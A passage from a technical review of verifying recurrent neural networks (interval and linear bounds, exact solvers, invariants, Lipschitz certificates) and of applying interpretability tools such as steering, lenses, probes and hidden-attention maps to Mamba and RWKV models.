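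| Weight gradients, TracIn | Parameters | Need summing over copies | One weight acts at every step |
| Weight editing | Parameters | Needs redesign | A tied edit changes all steps, and an untied one ends exact sharing |
| Pruning | Parameters, often with gradients | Needs redesign | Effects of removing single copies don't add up |
| Influence functions, K-FAC | Parameters and curvature | Need versions for shared weights | Curvature includes terms that pair different steps |
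| Fixed-point and stability analysis | Shared block as a repeatable map | Use the recurrent network | The unrolled graph ends at step $T$ |
| Integrated information | Physical causal structure | Does not carry over | It is zero for any feedforward system |

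## Formal verification with and without unrolling

Proofs about an unrolled network carry over to the recurrent original, but they get much harder to find as the number of steps grows. Some verifiers are built to handle long unrolled networks better. Others avoid unrolling by proving something about a single step that then holds for all steps.

### Verifying an unrolled network

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes a verification query as a network, a condition on its inputs, and a condition on its outputs that counts as a violation. The verifier searches the allowed inputs for a counterexample, which is an input that produces a violation. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

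The input to an unrolled network is the whole sequence. In the scalar example, $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, the inputs $(1, -0.2, 0.4)$ give an output of 0.55. Suppose each input may be off by up to 0.1, so the three inputs lie in $[0.9, 1.1]$, $[-0.3, -0.1]$ and $[0.3, 0.5]$, and we want to prove that the output stays below 0.8.

The verifier reads the weights from the network as fixed numbers and searches only over inputs and activations, so it doesn't need a constraint to keep the copies' weights equal. Here it reads 0.5 three times, and it would handle three different numbers the same way.

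This changes if the weights themselves are uncertain, for instance because someone plans to round them to fewer bits. In the earlier example, the shared weight is $-0.5$ and all three inputs are 1. If the weight can lie anywhere between $-0.6$ and $-0.4$, the tied network's output, $w^2 + w + 1$, stays between 0.75 and 0.76. If each copy's weight can vary separately, the output is $w_3(w_2 + 1) + 1$, which ranges from 0.64 to 0.84. A proof for the untied network would still cover the tied one, but a verifier that ignores the tying can't prove the properties that hold only when the weights are tied.

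Akintunde and colleagues built the first verifier of this kind, RNSVerify, in 2019. It unrolls the network to the longest sequence of interest and then applies existing methods for feedforward networks. Jacoby and colleagues call this the only general approach to verifying recurrent networks before their own.

Unrolling a network with $n$ memory units, which store neurons' values for the next step, adds $(t-1)n$ nodes for $t$ steps. A network with two recurrent layers of 32 units therefore gains 256 nodes over five steps. The number of nodes grows linearly with the number of steps, but exact verification can take time exponential in the number of neurons. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative acts as one of two linear functions, so $k$ such units allow up to $2^k$ combinations. Verification is NP-complete even for simple feedforward ReLU networks.

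### Interval bounds

One can avoid this search by settling for bounds. The simplest method in Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) replaces every number in the computation with an interval. To add two intervals, one adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends, and a ReLU applies to each end separately. For the scalar example this gives

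$$h_1 \in [0.9,\ 1.1], \qquad h_2 \in [0.15,\ 0.45], \qquad h_3 \in [0.375,\ 0.725]$$

The output can't reach 0.8, so the property holds. The interval widths are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. Each step halves the previous width and adds 0.2 for the new input, so the width never exceeds 0.4, however long the sequence is.

If the recurrent weight is 1.5 instead, all three units stay active and the widths are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95. If the units stay active for ten steps, the width reaches 22.7. These intervals are exact because the output never falls when an input rises and each input enters the computation only once. The network itself magnifies small errors, so a more precise verifier would compute the same intervals.

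In other cases, the verifier causes the widening. Add a second unit to the scalar network that is identical to the first and receives the same inputs, and let the output be the difference between the two. The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic computes

$$[0.375,\ 0.725] - [0.375,\ 0.725] = [-0.35,\ 0.35]$$

because each interval records how large or small one unit can be, but not that the two units always have the same value. The correlation between them is lost.

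Recurrence can make this worse, because the loose interval becomes an input to the next step. In the two-unit parity network, the answer after each step is $a_t - 2b_t$. Suppose that each input can be any number from 0 to 1, so that nothing is known about the bits. The true answer always stays between 0 and 1, but the interval bounds keep growing:

| Step | True range of the answer | Interval bounds |
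|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | −4 to 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | −6 to 4 |

The unit $b$ is positive only when $a$ is above 1, and the subtraction depends on that relation. Intervals bound $a$ and $b$ separately, so they include impossible states such as a large $b$ with $a = 0$.

### Tighter bounds for unrolled networks

Zonotopes are sets that keep some of these correlations. Albarghouthi writes each uncertain quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from $-1$ to 1. With the inputs written as $1 + 0.1\epsilon_1$, $-0.2 + 0.1\epsilon_2$ and $0.4 + 0.1\epsilon_3$, the scalar network's output is

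$$h_3 = 0.55 + 0.025\,\epsilon_1 + 0.05\,\epsilon_2 + 0.1\,\epsilon_3$$

The identical second unit has the same expression, so the difference is exactly 0.

This works perfectly only while every ReLU stays on one side of zero. If its argument $z$ can range from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, no single linear expression describes the result. The zonotope method encloses the ReLU in a band between two parallel lines,

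$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \lambda z + u(1 - \lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}$$

and adds a new symbol for the position inside the band. For $l = -0.1$ and $u = 0.3$, the slope is 0.75 and the band is 0.075 high. Two identical units with this range each get their own new symbol, so the method places their difference between $-0.075$ and 0.075. That is no longer exact, but interval arithmetic would give $-0.3$ to 0.3.

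POPQORN, which Ko and colleagues published in 2019, uses upper and lower linear bounds of this kind for recurrent networks. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, build on it and show how it works. The verifier first computes a range for the argument of every unit at every step. It then starts from one output and moves backwards, replacing each activation function with a line. If $c_t$ is the row of coefficients that multiplies the state after step $t$, the row for the previous state is

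$$c_{t-1} = (c_t \odot \lambda_t)\,W$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\lambda_t$ contains the slopes of the chosen lines, and $W$ is the recurrent weight matrix. The matrix is the same at every step, but the slopes differ because the units have different ranges at each step. The result is a bound that is linear in the inputs, so its maximum over the allowed inputs has a simple formula.

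In the scalar example, all slopes are 1, so the coefficients on the inputs are the derivatives 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They sum to 1.75, so errors of 0.1 change the output by at most 0.175, which agrees with the interval of width 0.35.

Lin and Hong note that the error from one enclosing band passes through the recurrent weights at every later step. Bands at early steps can therefore add the most error. To remove the band from an early ReLU unit, they split the unit's input range at zero and verify the two halves separately. The ReLU is exactly linear on each half, so it needs no band.

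In an illustrative two-step classifier with assumed numbers, one unit at step 1 has a pre-activation between $-0.04$ and 0.09, and another at step 2 has one between $-0.02$ and 0.05. The verifier first computes that the correct class scores at least 0.18 and the best rival at most 0.21, which isn't enough for a proof. It then splits the step-1 unit into two cases. When the pre-activation is positive, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19. When it is negative, the bounds are 0.27 and 0.17. The correct class wins in both cases, so the property is proved without splitting the step-2 unit.

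Splitting $k$ units can create $2^k$ subproblems, so the method must choose which units to split. Lin and Hong rank the units by SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each unit's contribution to the correct class's score, and split the high-ranking ones from the earliest step onwards. A poor ranking wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because each pair of halves still covers every case. They tested the method on simple recurrent networks that classified CIFAR10 images, presented as sequences, and handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes. They report that it verified more inputs than linear bounds alone but took longer.

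### Exact verification

Exact verifiers encode the network as constraints and let a solver search the combinations. For a ReLU $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $l \le z \le u$, one standard encoding uses a variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

These constraints force $y = z$ if $\delta = 1$ and $y = 0$ if $\delta = 0$. With linear layers and linear properties, the whole query is a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist. The encoding loses no correlations, so it would give exactly 0 for the two identical units.

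*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies this to recurrent networks that control a simulated device. The network's action changes its next observation, so the unrolled graph also contains a model of the environment at every step. The method first computes bounds step by step. If these don't show whether the property holds, the method uses them to find ReLUs whose arguments have a known sign. Those ReLUs need no binary variable $\delta$, and the solver handles the remaining problem. In the scalar example, all three arguments are positive, so no binary variables would remain.

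A small example in the paper shows why both stages are useful. A recurrent network receives two inputs between 0 and 1 at each step, and its output is always 0. Bound propagation gives upper limits of 1, 2 and 3 for the first three steps. It therefore can't prove that the output is at most 2 after step 3, but the exact stage can.

Their comparison with older methods used a simulated lunar lander, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. Each method had to determine whether the lander's tilt stays below a limit after a given number of steps. The table shows the run times in seconds for one of the three limits they tested, with a timeout of 10,000 seconds.

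| Steps | RNSVerify (2019) | Direct encoding (Hosseini and Lomuscio) | Direct encoding with bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 437 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 6 | timeout | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| 10 | timeout | 2,241 | 553 |

All three methods give the solver separate variables for every step. The direct encoding therefore still unrolls the computation, but it doesn't first build an equivalent feedforward network. At five steps it is about 100 times faster than RNSVerify. This means much of RNSVerify's slowness came from its encoding rather than from unrolling itself. The newer methods' running times still grow quickly with the number of steps.

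Bound propagation alone settled all the checks at steps 1 and 2, one of three at step 3 and none after that. Hosseini and colleagues say their additions gave a speed-up of around an order of magnitude at later steps, but their figures for step 10 give a factor of 3.5 to 4.

### Invariants

An invariant can cover sequences of every length with a single proof. Suppose that no input to the scalar network exceeds 1.1. Then $h \le 2.2$ is an invariant. It holds at the start because $h_0 = 0$, and if it holds before a step, the state after the step is at most

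$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 \times 2.2 + 1.1) = 2.2$$

By induction, the state never exceeds 2.2. The proof covers only one step, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. With a recurrent weight of 1.5, no constant upper bound works, because inputs of 1.1 make the state grow without limit.

The parity network also has the invariant $0 \le a - 2b \le 1$. If it holds before a step and the new input $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $s = a - 2b + x$ is between 0 and 2. Over that range, the new answer $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the invariant still holds. It works where intervals fail because it constrains $a$ and $b$ together.

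Finding an invariant is harder than checking one, and the general problem is undecidable. Jacoby and colleagues therefore search only for bounds of a fixed form, in which each memory unit's value $m$ at step $t$ satisfies

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \;\le\; m_t \;\le\; \alpha_u\,(t-1)$$

The factor is $t-1$ because the memory unit holds the neuron's value from the previous step. Such bounds are checked on a feedforward "snapshot" of a single step. Each memory unit becomes an ordinary input, limited by the proposed bounds, and one extra input represents $t$. The snapshot has just one more node than the original network, however many steps the property covers.

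An ordinary feedforward verifier then checks whether the bounds still hold after one more step, which would make them an invariant, and whether they imply the desired property. The method loosens the bounds if they aren't an invariant, and tightens them if they are an invariant but don't imply the property. For a single memory unit, this is a binary search for $\alpha_u$. When a layer has several memory units, changing one bound can invalidate another, so the method uses a mixed-integer program to choose all of the layer's bounds together. The program covers all the time steps, but only one layer at a time.

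The running example is the network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with inputs between $-3$ and 3 and a limit of five steps. Let $m_t = h_{t-1}$ be the value carried into step $t$. The bound $m_t \le 3(t-1)$ is an invariant because each step adds at most 3. The output after step $t$ is therefore at most $3t$, so it can't reach 16 within five steps.

Jacoby and colleagues first tested their method on a small speaker-recognition network with one hidden layer, on which RNSVerify could also run. Both tools proved every query, but RNSVerify's run time grew much faster with sequence length. For a query with 180 steps, their tool needed 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify hadn't finished after 24 hours. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because the later direct encodings are also far faster than RNSVerify.

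The main benchmark used six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons. Each had one or two recurrent layers of two to eight memory units, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons and an output for each of 20 speakers. For each network, the researchers took 25 random inputs, held each one constant over time, and varied the sequence length from 2 to 20. This gave 2,850 queries to test whether changes of at most 0.01 to the inputs could make the second-highest-scoring speaker overtake the highest. A proof therefore rules out a switch to that speaker but doesn't cover the other 18.

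The tool proved 1,919 of the queries, or 67%, and was inconclusive on the other 931. Its median run time was 5.4 seconds, its mean 49 seconds and its maximum 5,701 seconds. It spent 85% of this time checking proposed invariants. The success rate depended strongly on the number of memory units and steps. The table gives the number of queries proved out of 25.

| Memory units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
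|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline with length to their linear bounds, which keep growing with $t$ even when the network's state doesn't. In the scalar example with inputs of at most 1.1, the smallest $\alpha_u$ that works is 1.1. At step 10 this limits the memory unit to 9.9 and the next state to 6.05, though the state can never exceed 2.2. With a recurrent weight of 1.5, no $\alpha_u$ works for three or more steps, because the largest possible state grows exponentially.

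The template also bounds each unit separately, so it can't express an invariant such as the one for parity. Jacoby and colleagues mention concurrent work that computes polytope invariants, which can relate several units to each other.

Unrolling may be better for short sequences. For the network with eight memory units, the number of proofs already fell from 25 to 5 when the length rose from two steps to three. Unrolling its memory for three steps adds only 16 nodes, and an exact method would not lose proofs to loose bounds. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches on that network.

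Hosseini and colleagues generate invariants from the sets of states the system can reach. They start from the initial states, add those reachable after one step, then after two, and so on. If a step adds no new states, the collected set is an invariant. They also start from all conceivable states and apply the step repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies the property. They prove that verification over unlimited time is undecidable for these systems, so neither search is certain to finish.

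Nevertheless, they proved that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. Checking each of four limits on the pole's angle took 5 to 12 seconds. The real equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, which they replaced with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proof applies only to the approximate equations.

To disprove that a system eventually reaches a goal, a verifier can search for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. The system can repeat this loop forever, so a finite unrolled path can refute a claim about unlimited time.

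### Equilibrium models

An equilibrium model returns a fixed point $h^*$ of its block, so a verifier can work with the equation that defines $h^*$ and needs no steps at all. Let $X$ be the set of allowed inputs. The query asks whether there are an $x$ and an $h$ such that

$$x \in X, \qquad h = f(h, x; W), \qquad h \text{ violates the property}$$

One copy of the shared block, with an equation setting its output equal to its input, describes the network's fixed points without unrolling. A solver that handles ReLU constraints can also handle this equation. If it proves that no solution violates the property, the property holds at every fixed point for every allowed input.

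For the scalar block with a constant input $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the equation is $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h + x)$. Its only solution is $h = 2x$, so the fixed point lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Interval arithmetic gives the same range without solving the equation. For any allowed input, the block maps every state in $[1.8, 2.2]$ back into that interval. The block is a contraction, so applying it repeatedly from any point in the interval converges to the unique fixed point. The sequence never leaves the interval, so the fixed point is inside it.

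A contraction also limits how far the fixed point moves when the input changes. Let $h^*$ and $h'^*$ be the fixed points for inputs $x$ and $x'$, and suppose that changing the input changes the block's result by at most $L_x$ times as much. Then

$$\|h^* - h'^*\| = \|f(h^*, x; W) - f(h'^*, x'; W)\| \le c\,\|h^* - h'^*\| + L_x\,\|x - x'\|$$

and therefore

$$\|h^* - h'^*\| \le \frac{L_x}{1 - c}\,\|x - x'\|$$

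With $c = 0.5$ and $L_x = 1$, an input error of 0.1 moves the fixed point by at most 0.2, which again gives the range from 1.8 to 2.2. The factor $1/(1-c)$ becomes large as $c$ approaches 1, so this bound is of little use for blocks that barely contract.

For a model without a proof of contraction, the solver query can still be run, but its result is less informative. If the block has several fixed points, the verifier must prove the property for all of them, even those the model's root-finder would never return. If the block has no fixed point for some input, the query finds no violation for that input, even though the deployed model still produces an output. The root-finder also stops slightly short of the fixed point, so a complete proof must also bound that error.

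A certificate for the fixed point doesn't cover a network that stops before reaching it. Starting from 0, the scalar network reaches $1.875x$ after four steps. For $x = 0.9$ this is 1.6875, which is outside the certified range of 1.8 to 2.2. Verifying a looped model that runs for a fixed number of steps requires either unrolling it or using an invariant that includes its starting state, such as the range from 0 to 2.2 in this example.

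### Lipschitz bounds

The verification queries so far concern particular inputs and the region around them. A Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. It is a number $L$ such that changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than $L$ times that distance. For the scalar network run for three steps from a fixed starting state, the smallest such number is

$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.15$$

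Errors of 0.1 in all three inputs have a total length of about 0.173, so the Lipschitz bound on the output error is about 0.198, compared with 0.175 for the linear bound. The Lipschitz bound is looser because it allows for an input error of length about 0.173 in the worst direction.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute such bounds for unrolled networks with the tanh activation. They adapt LipSDP, a method for feedforward networks, and compare two arbitrary runs of the same network. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the runs, $v_i$ for the argument of unit $i$ in the unrolled network and $\varphi_i$ for its activation. Since the slope of tanh is between 0 and 1,

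$$\Delta\varphi_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta\varphi_i) \ge 0$$

for every unit at every step. The method looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which there are non-negative multipliers $\lambda_i$ such that

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta\text{input}\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta\varphi_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta\varphi_i) \le 0$$

holds for all possible differences. The sum can't be negative for real runs of the network, so the inequality implies $\|\Delta y\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta\text{input}\|^2$, and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Because the weights are fixed, the left-hand side is a quadratic form. The requirement that it never be positive turns the search into a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with efficient solvers.

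Here "input" includes the starting state and the whole sequence. Some control systems restart their model often, so errors in the starting state don't have time to fade. Hamelbeck and Schiffer point out that earlier Lipschitz bounds for recurrent networks left these errors out.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 recurrent networks to predict the water levels in a simulated system of three connected tanks and unrolled them for 1 to 100 steps. The true Lipschitz constants are unknown, so they compared their certified upper bounds with lower bounds, which they found by using gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs with the largest relative change in output. The upper bound was less than 1% above the lower bound at one step and about 30% above it for long sequences. The true constant lies between the two, and they attribute most of the gap to looseness in their upper bound.

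Random testing did much worse than gradient ascent. Even with ten million random pairs, it found smaller values, and the shortfall grew with sequence length. These estimates therefore made the networks look safer than they were. The researchers also tried to tighten the certified bounds using the known limits on the inputs, but this reduced the bounds by only 1.1% on average.

The training procedure constrained each network's recurrent matrix to have norm below 1. This made the networks stable, and their Lipschitz bounds levelled off as the sequences got longer. The results don't show how tight the bounds would be for the unstable LSTMs that Miller and Hardt obtained from ordinary training, whose sensitivity may keep growing with sequence length.

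The paper reports no run times, but the size of the problem is easy to calculate. With $m$ inputs per step, $n$ state units and $N$ steps, the matrix in the semidefinite program has $mN + n(N+1)$ rows. Three inputs and ten state units would give 1,310 rows for 100 steps. The program bounds only the final output, so bounding the output at every step takes 100 programs, one for each sequence length.

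The alternative is to guarantee stability through the design of the network. Hamelbeck and Schiffer describe Revay and colleagues' recurrent equilibrium networks, whose parameters always satisfy a condition that limits how much the network can amplify its inputs. The guarantee needs no unrolling and holds for sequences of any length. But this approach restricts which networks one can train, so it doesn't help with a network that already exists.

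### How large a network can be

The largest network verified exactly in these studies is the one for Hosseini and colleagues' lander, which has two recurrent layers of 32 units each. Over ten steps, this amounts to 640 ReLUs plus ten copies of the environment model, and a check takes roughly seven to nine minutes on a 16-core workstation. In a task with several agents, each with two recurrent layers of only eight units, verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. Methods that only compute bounds avoid the exponential search but fail more often on long sequences.

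These methods also depend on the type of network. Jacoby and colleagues handle simple recurrent networks with ReLUs and leave LSTMs to future work. Hosseini and colleagues' framework allows LSTMs and other models with memory, but they test it only on simple recurrent networks. Their exact solver needs piecewise-linear functions. A transformer's attention multiplies activations together and normalises the results with exponentials, so one would have to approximate it before using the solver.

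Numerical errors can also affect the solvers. Jacoby and colleagues' method should prove fewer queries as sequences get longer, but in a few cases it proved more. They traced this to numerical instability in the optimiser or the feedforward verifier. The reliability of a proof computed in floating-point arithmetic therefore depends on how well the solver handles rounding.

For looped language models, the main obstacle to verification is the size of a single step, not the recurrence. Unrolling Ouro-1.4B for its four steps makes the problem four times larger, but one step is already a 24-layer transformer with about 1.4 billion parameters. An invariant would avoid the fourfold increase, but the remaining problem would still be far larger than any in these experiments.

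## Interpretability tools on networks recurrent in time

Interpretability tools prove less than formal verification does, but they run on much larger networks. Researchers have used them on recurrent language models with billions of parameters, mainly Mamba and RWKV. Layers in these models keep a fixed-size state and update it at every token, whereas attention in a transformer has access to all earlier tokens.

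*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews methods developed mostly on transformers. Its open questions include how recurrent states store information and how to trace causal effects across updates to those states.

### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV. All three operate on the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its result, and Mamba and RWKV have one too. Both models are recurrent across tokens, but at each token their layers run once, in order, and each layer has its own weights, so a tool that reads the stream at one layer needs no unrolling.

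The first tool steers a model's behaviour. For a behaviour $z$, such as refusing requests, one averages the stream $r_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ over answers that show the behaviour and over answers that don't, and takes the difference:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[r_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[r_\ell \mid \text{not } z]$$

Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the stream while the model runs should make the behaviour more or less likely. Paulo and co-authors tested seven behaviours on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and on BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it barely affected sycophancy in either. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, steering affected RWKV less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently across layers.

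They had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because everything the model remembers has to fit into a small state. So they computed the same kind of difference for the state and added that instead, which also worked. Adding a "French minus English" vector once, at the last token of the prompt, made RWKV write its story in French. Steering the stream normally requires adding the vector at every token, whereas the recurrence carries a change of state forward. Using both methods together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because steering the stream already changes the state.

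The second tool, the tuned lens, predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth, as in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, however, both lenses mostly returned the current input token. These Mamba models use the same matrix to encode input tokens and to produce output tokens, so a state that has hardly changed since the input decodes back to the input token. This weight sharing is unrelated to recurrence, but it affects how the lens's output should be interpreted.

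For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could still find the right answer on hard Bob questions. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over eleven tasks, a probe based on the difference in means scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Scores varied widely between tasks. On Mamba, the same probe scored 0.98 for sentiment and 0.49 for modular arithmetic, which the model did poorly on even for Alice.

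Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools largely work without changes. Their results are good evidence that this holds for tools that treat each layer as a unit, but those tools don't examine the recurrence inside the layer. The researchers tried no circuit methods and left the recurrent state largely to later work.

### One wide layer instead of a deep stack

Mamba's recurrence is linear in its state, which allows a second feedforward form besides the unrolled stack. Take the simplest linear recurrence, with fixed matrices and a starting state of zero:

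$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Substituting each state into the next gives

$$h_1 = Bx_1, \qquad h_2 = ABx_1 + Bx_2, \qquad h_3 = A^2Bx_1 + ABx_2 + Bx_3$$

and in general

$$y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} C A^{t-s} B\, x_s$$

So every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The whole recurrence is one matrix $M$ applied to the sequence, with $M_{ts} = CA^{t-s}B$ for $s \le t$ and zero elsewhere. With $A = 0.5$, $B = C = 1$ and the inputs used earlier,

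$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -0.2 \\ 0.4 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0.3 \\ 0.55 \end{bmatrix}$$

These are the states of the scalar ReLU network, because all its ReLUs were active for those inputs. If the second input is $-0.8$ instead, the ReLU network's second state is 0 and its output is 0.4. The matrix gives 0.25 because it passes on the negative state that the ReLU sets to 0. A nonlinear recurrence therefore has no single matrix that works for all inputs, so unrolling it in general needs the deep stack.

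For 1,024 tokens, the stack has 1,024 layers. The matrix is a single layer with 524,800 nonzero entries. These entries take 1,024 different values because each depends only on the distance $t - s$.

The two forms also allow different experiments. The matrix has no intermediate states, so one can't patch $h_2$ in it, but each entry gives the influence of one token on one output. Setting the entry 0.25 to zero removes the first token's influence on the third output and leaves the second output unchanged. Overwriting the state after step 1 would change both outputs.

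### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba's matrices depend on the input. At each token, a layer computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ and vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$, and then uses

$$\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

in place of fixed $A$ and $B$. Since $A$ is negative, a large step size erases most of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a small one keeps the old state. The same substitution as before gives

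$$M_{ts} = C_t \Big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t} \bar A_k\Big) \bar B_s$$

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) calls this a hidden attention matrix, because it gives a weight to every pair of tokens and the weights depend on the text. If the state has one unit and $A = -1$, the product between tokens 1 and 3 is $e^{-(\Delta_2 + \Delta_3)}$. When both step sizes are 0.1, 82% of what token 1 added to the state remains at token 3. If $\Delta_3$ is 2 instead, only 12% remains.

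In a transformer, the attention weights for each token are positive and add up to 1, while Mamba's can be negative and have any sum. Mamba also has far more attention matrices, because every channel has its own. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, compared with three attention heads in a similar transformer. The resemblance to attention still goes beyond notation. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) shows that a single simplified Mamba layer can emulate linear self-attention, a form of attention without the softmax.

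These matrices let Ali and colleagues apply attention-based explanation methods to Mamba. One method, attention rollout, averages the matrices over the channels of each layer, adds the identity matrix for the skip connection, and multiplies the results across layers. This produces a map of each image patch's estimated influence on the classification. A second method also uses gradients for the predicted class. They tested the maps on small image classifiers by removing pixels, most relevant first or least relevant first, and tracking accuracy. They also checked how well the maps outlined the object in the image. Each cell gives the score for Mamba and then for the transformer.

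| Method | Accuracy, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly outlined, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 / 20.7 | 34.0 / 40.8 | 67.6 / 59.7 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 43.5 | 71.0 / 66.8 |
| With class gradients | 16.6 / 15.4 | 39.6 / 48.1 | 74.7 / 79.3 |

The maps are clearly informative, but the table doesn't show which architecture is easier to explain. Mamba's accuracy often falls faster whichever pixels are removed first, so it may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, as Ali and colleagues point out.

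The hidden attention matrix covers only part of a Mamba block. It leaves out the short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, the gate that multiplies the recurrence's output by a signal computed from the block's input, and the normalisation that follows. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) includes these parts by writing the gate, the activations and the normalisation as diagonal matrices that depend on the input. The paper also covers the RWKV and Griffin architectures. Its larger matrix still omits biases.

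Even a complete matrix would describe the layer at only one input, because changing a token also changes the step sizes and therefore the matrix. For example, if a gate equals its own input, the layer computes $y = x \cdot x$, so at $x = 3$ the matrix entry is 3 but the derivative is 6. Attention weights in a transformer have the same limitation, since they also depend on the tokens they multiply.

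### Gradients and relevance through time

A gradient method includes the effect of the gates, but it has to pass through every step. In an unrolled network, the influence of an early state on the last one is a product of derivative matrices:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_s} = J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{s+1}$$

In the scalar network, each factor is 0.5 while the ReLUs are active, so after 20 steps the product is about one millionth. With a recurrent weight of 1.5, it would be about 3,300. These are the vanishing and exploding gradients that make recurrent networks hard to train. A vanishing gradient correctly measures how much a tiny change to an early input would alter the output, but it can mislead when used for attribution. If the early input has pushed a gate far into its flat region, a tiny change has almost no effect, but removing the input altogether might reopen the gate and change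 the output a lot.

LSTMs reduce the problem with a memory cell,

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $f_t$, the forget gate, lies between 0 and 1, and $i_t \odot g_t$ is the new content. Along the direct path from one cell state to a later one, the derivative is the product of the forget gates. With gates of 0.99, 37% is left after 100 steps, but with gates of 0.9 it is less than 0.003%. The gates also depend on earlier outputs, which adds further terms that can still vanish or explode. In Mamba, the factors $\bar A_k$ are between 0 and 1 as well, so the direct path can fade but not explode.

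Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. The shares must always add up to the score, a requirement called conservation. For a linear layer, the natural share of input $x_s$ is its weight times its value. The three inputs in the example get 0.25, $-0.1$ and 0.4, which add up to the output of 0.55.

Gates break this simple rule. For $y = x \cdot x$, multiplying the derivative by the input gives $2x^2$, which is twice the output. One repair is to treat the gate as a constant and send all the relevance through the signal it multiplies. Ali and colleagues describe earlier work that did this for the softmax and normalisation in transformers. *MambaLRP* (2024) checks relevance propagation through Mamba layer by layer and redesigns the rules for the layers where conservation fails.

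With all its gates frozen, Mamba's recurrence becomes $y = Mx$, and token $s$ contributes $M_{ts}x_s$ to output $t$. Relevance propagation with frozen gates therefore uses the same matrix as hidden attention, but multiplies each weight by the input it acts on.

Freezing a gate can also hide the influence of the token that controls it. Suppose the output is $x_2$ if token 1 opens a gate, and 0 otherwise. With the gate frozen, token 2 gets all the relevance and token 1 gets none, although deleting token 1 would reduce the output to 0. Conservation also doesn't lengthen the network's memory. If the scalar network receives twenty inputs of 1, the first input's share of the output is about two millionths. This share is accurate, because inputs to this network quickly lose their influence.

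### Reading and changing the state

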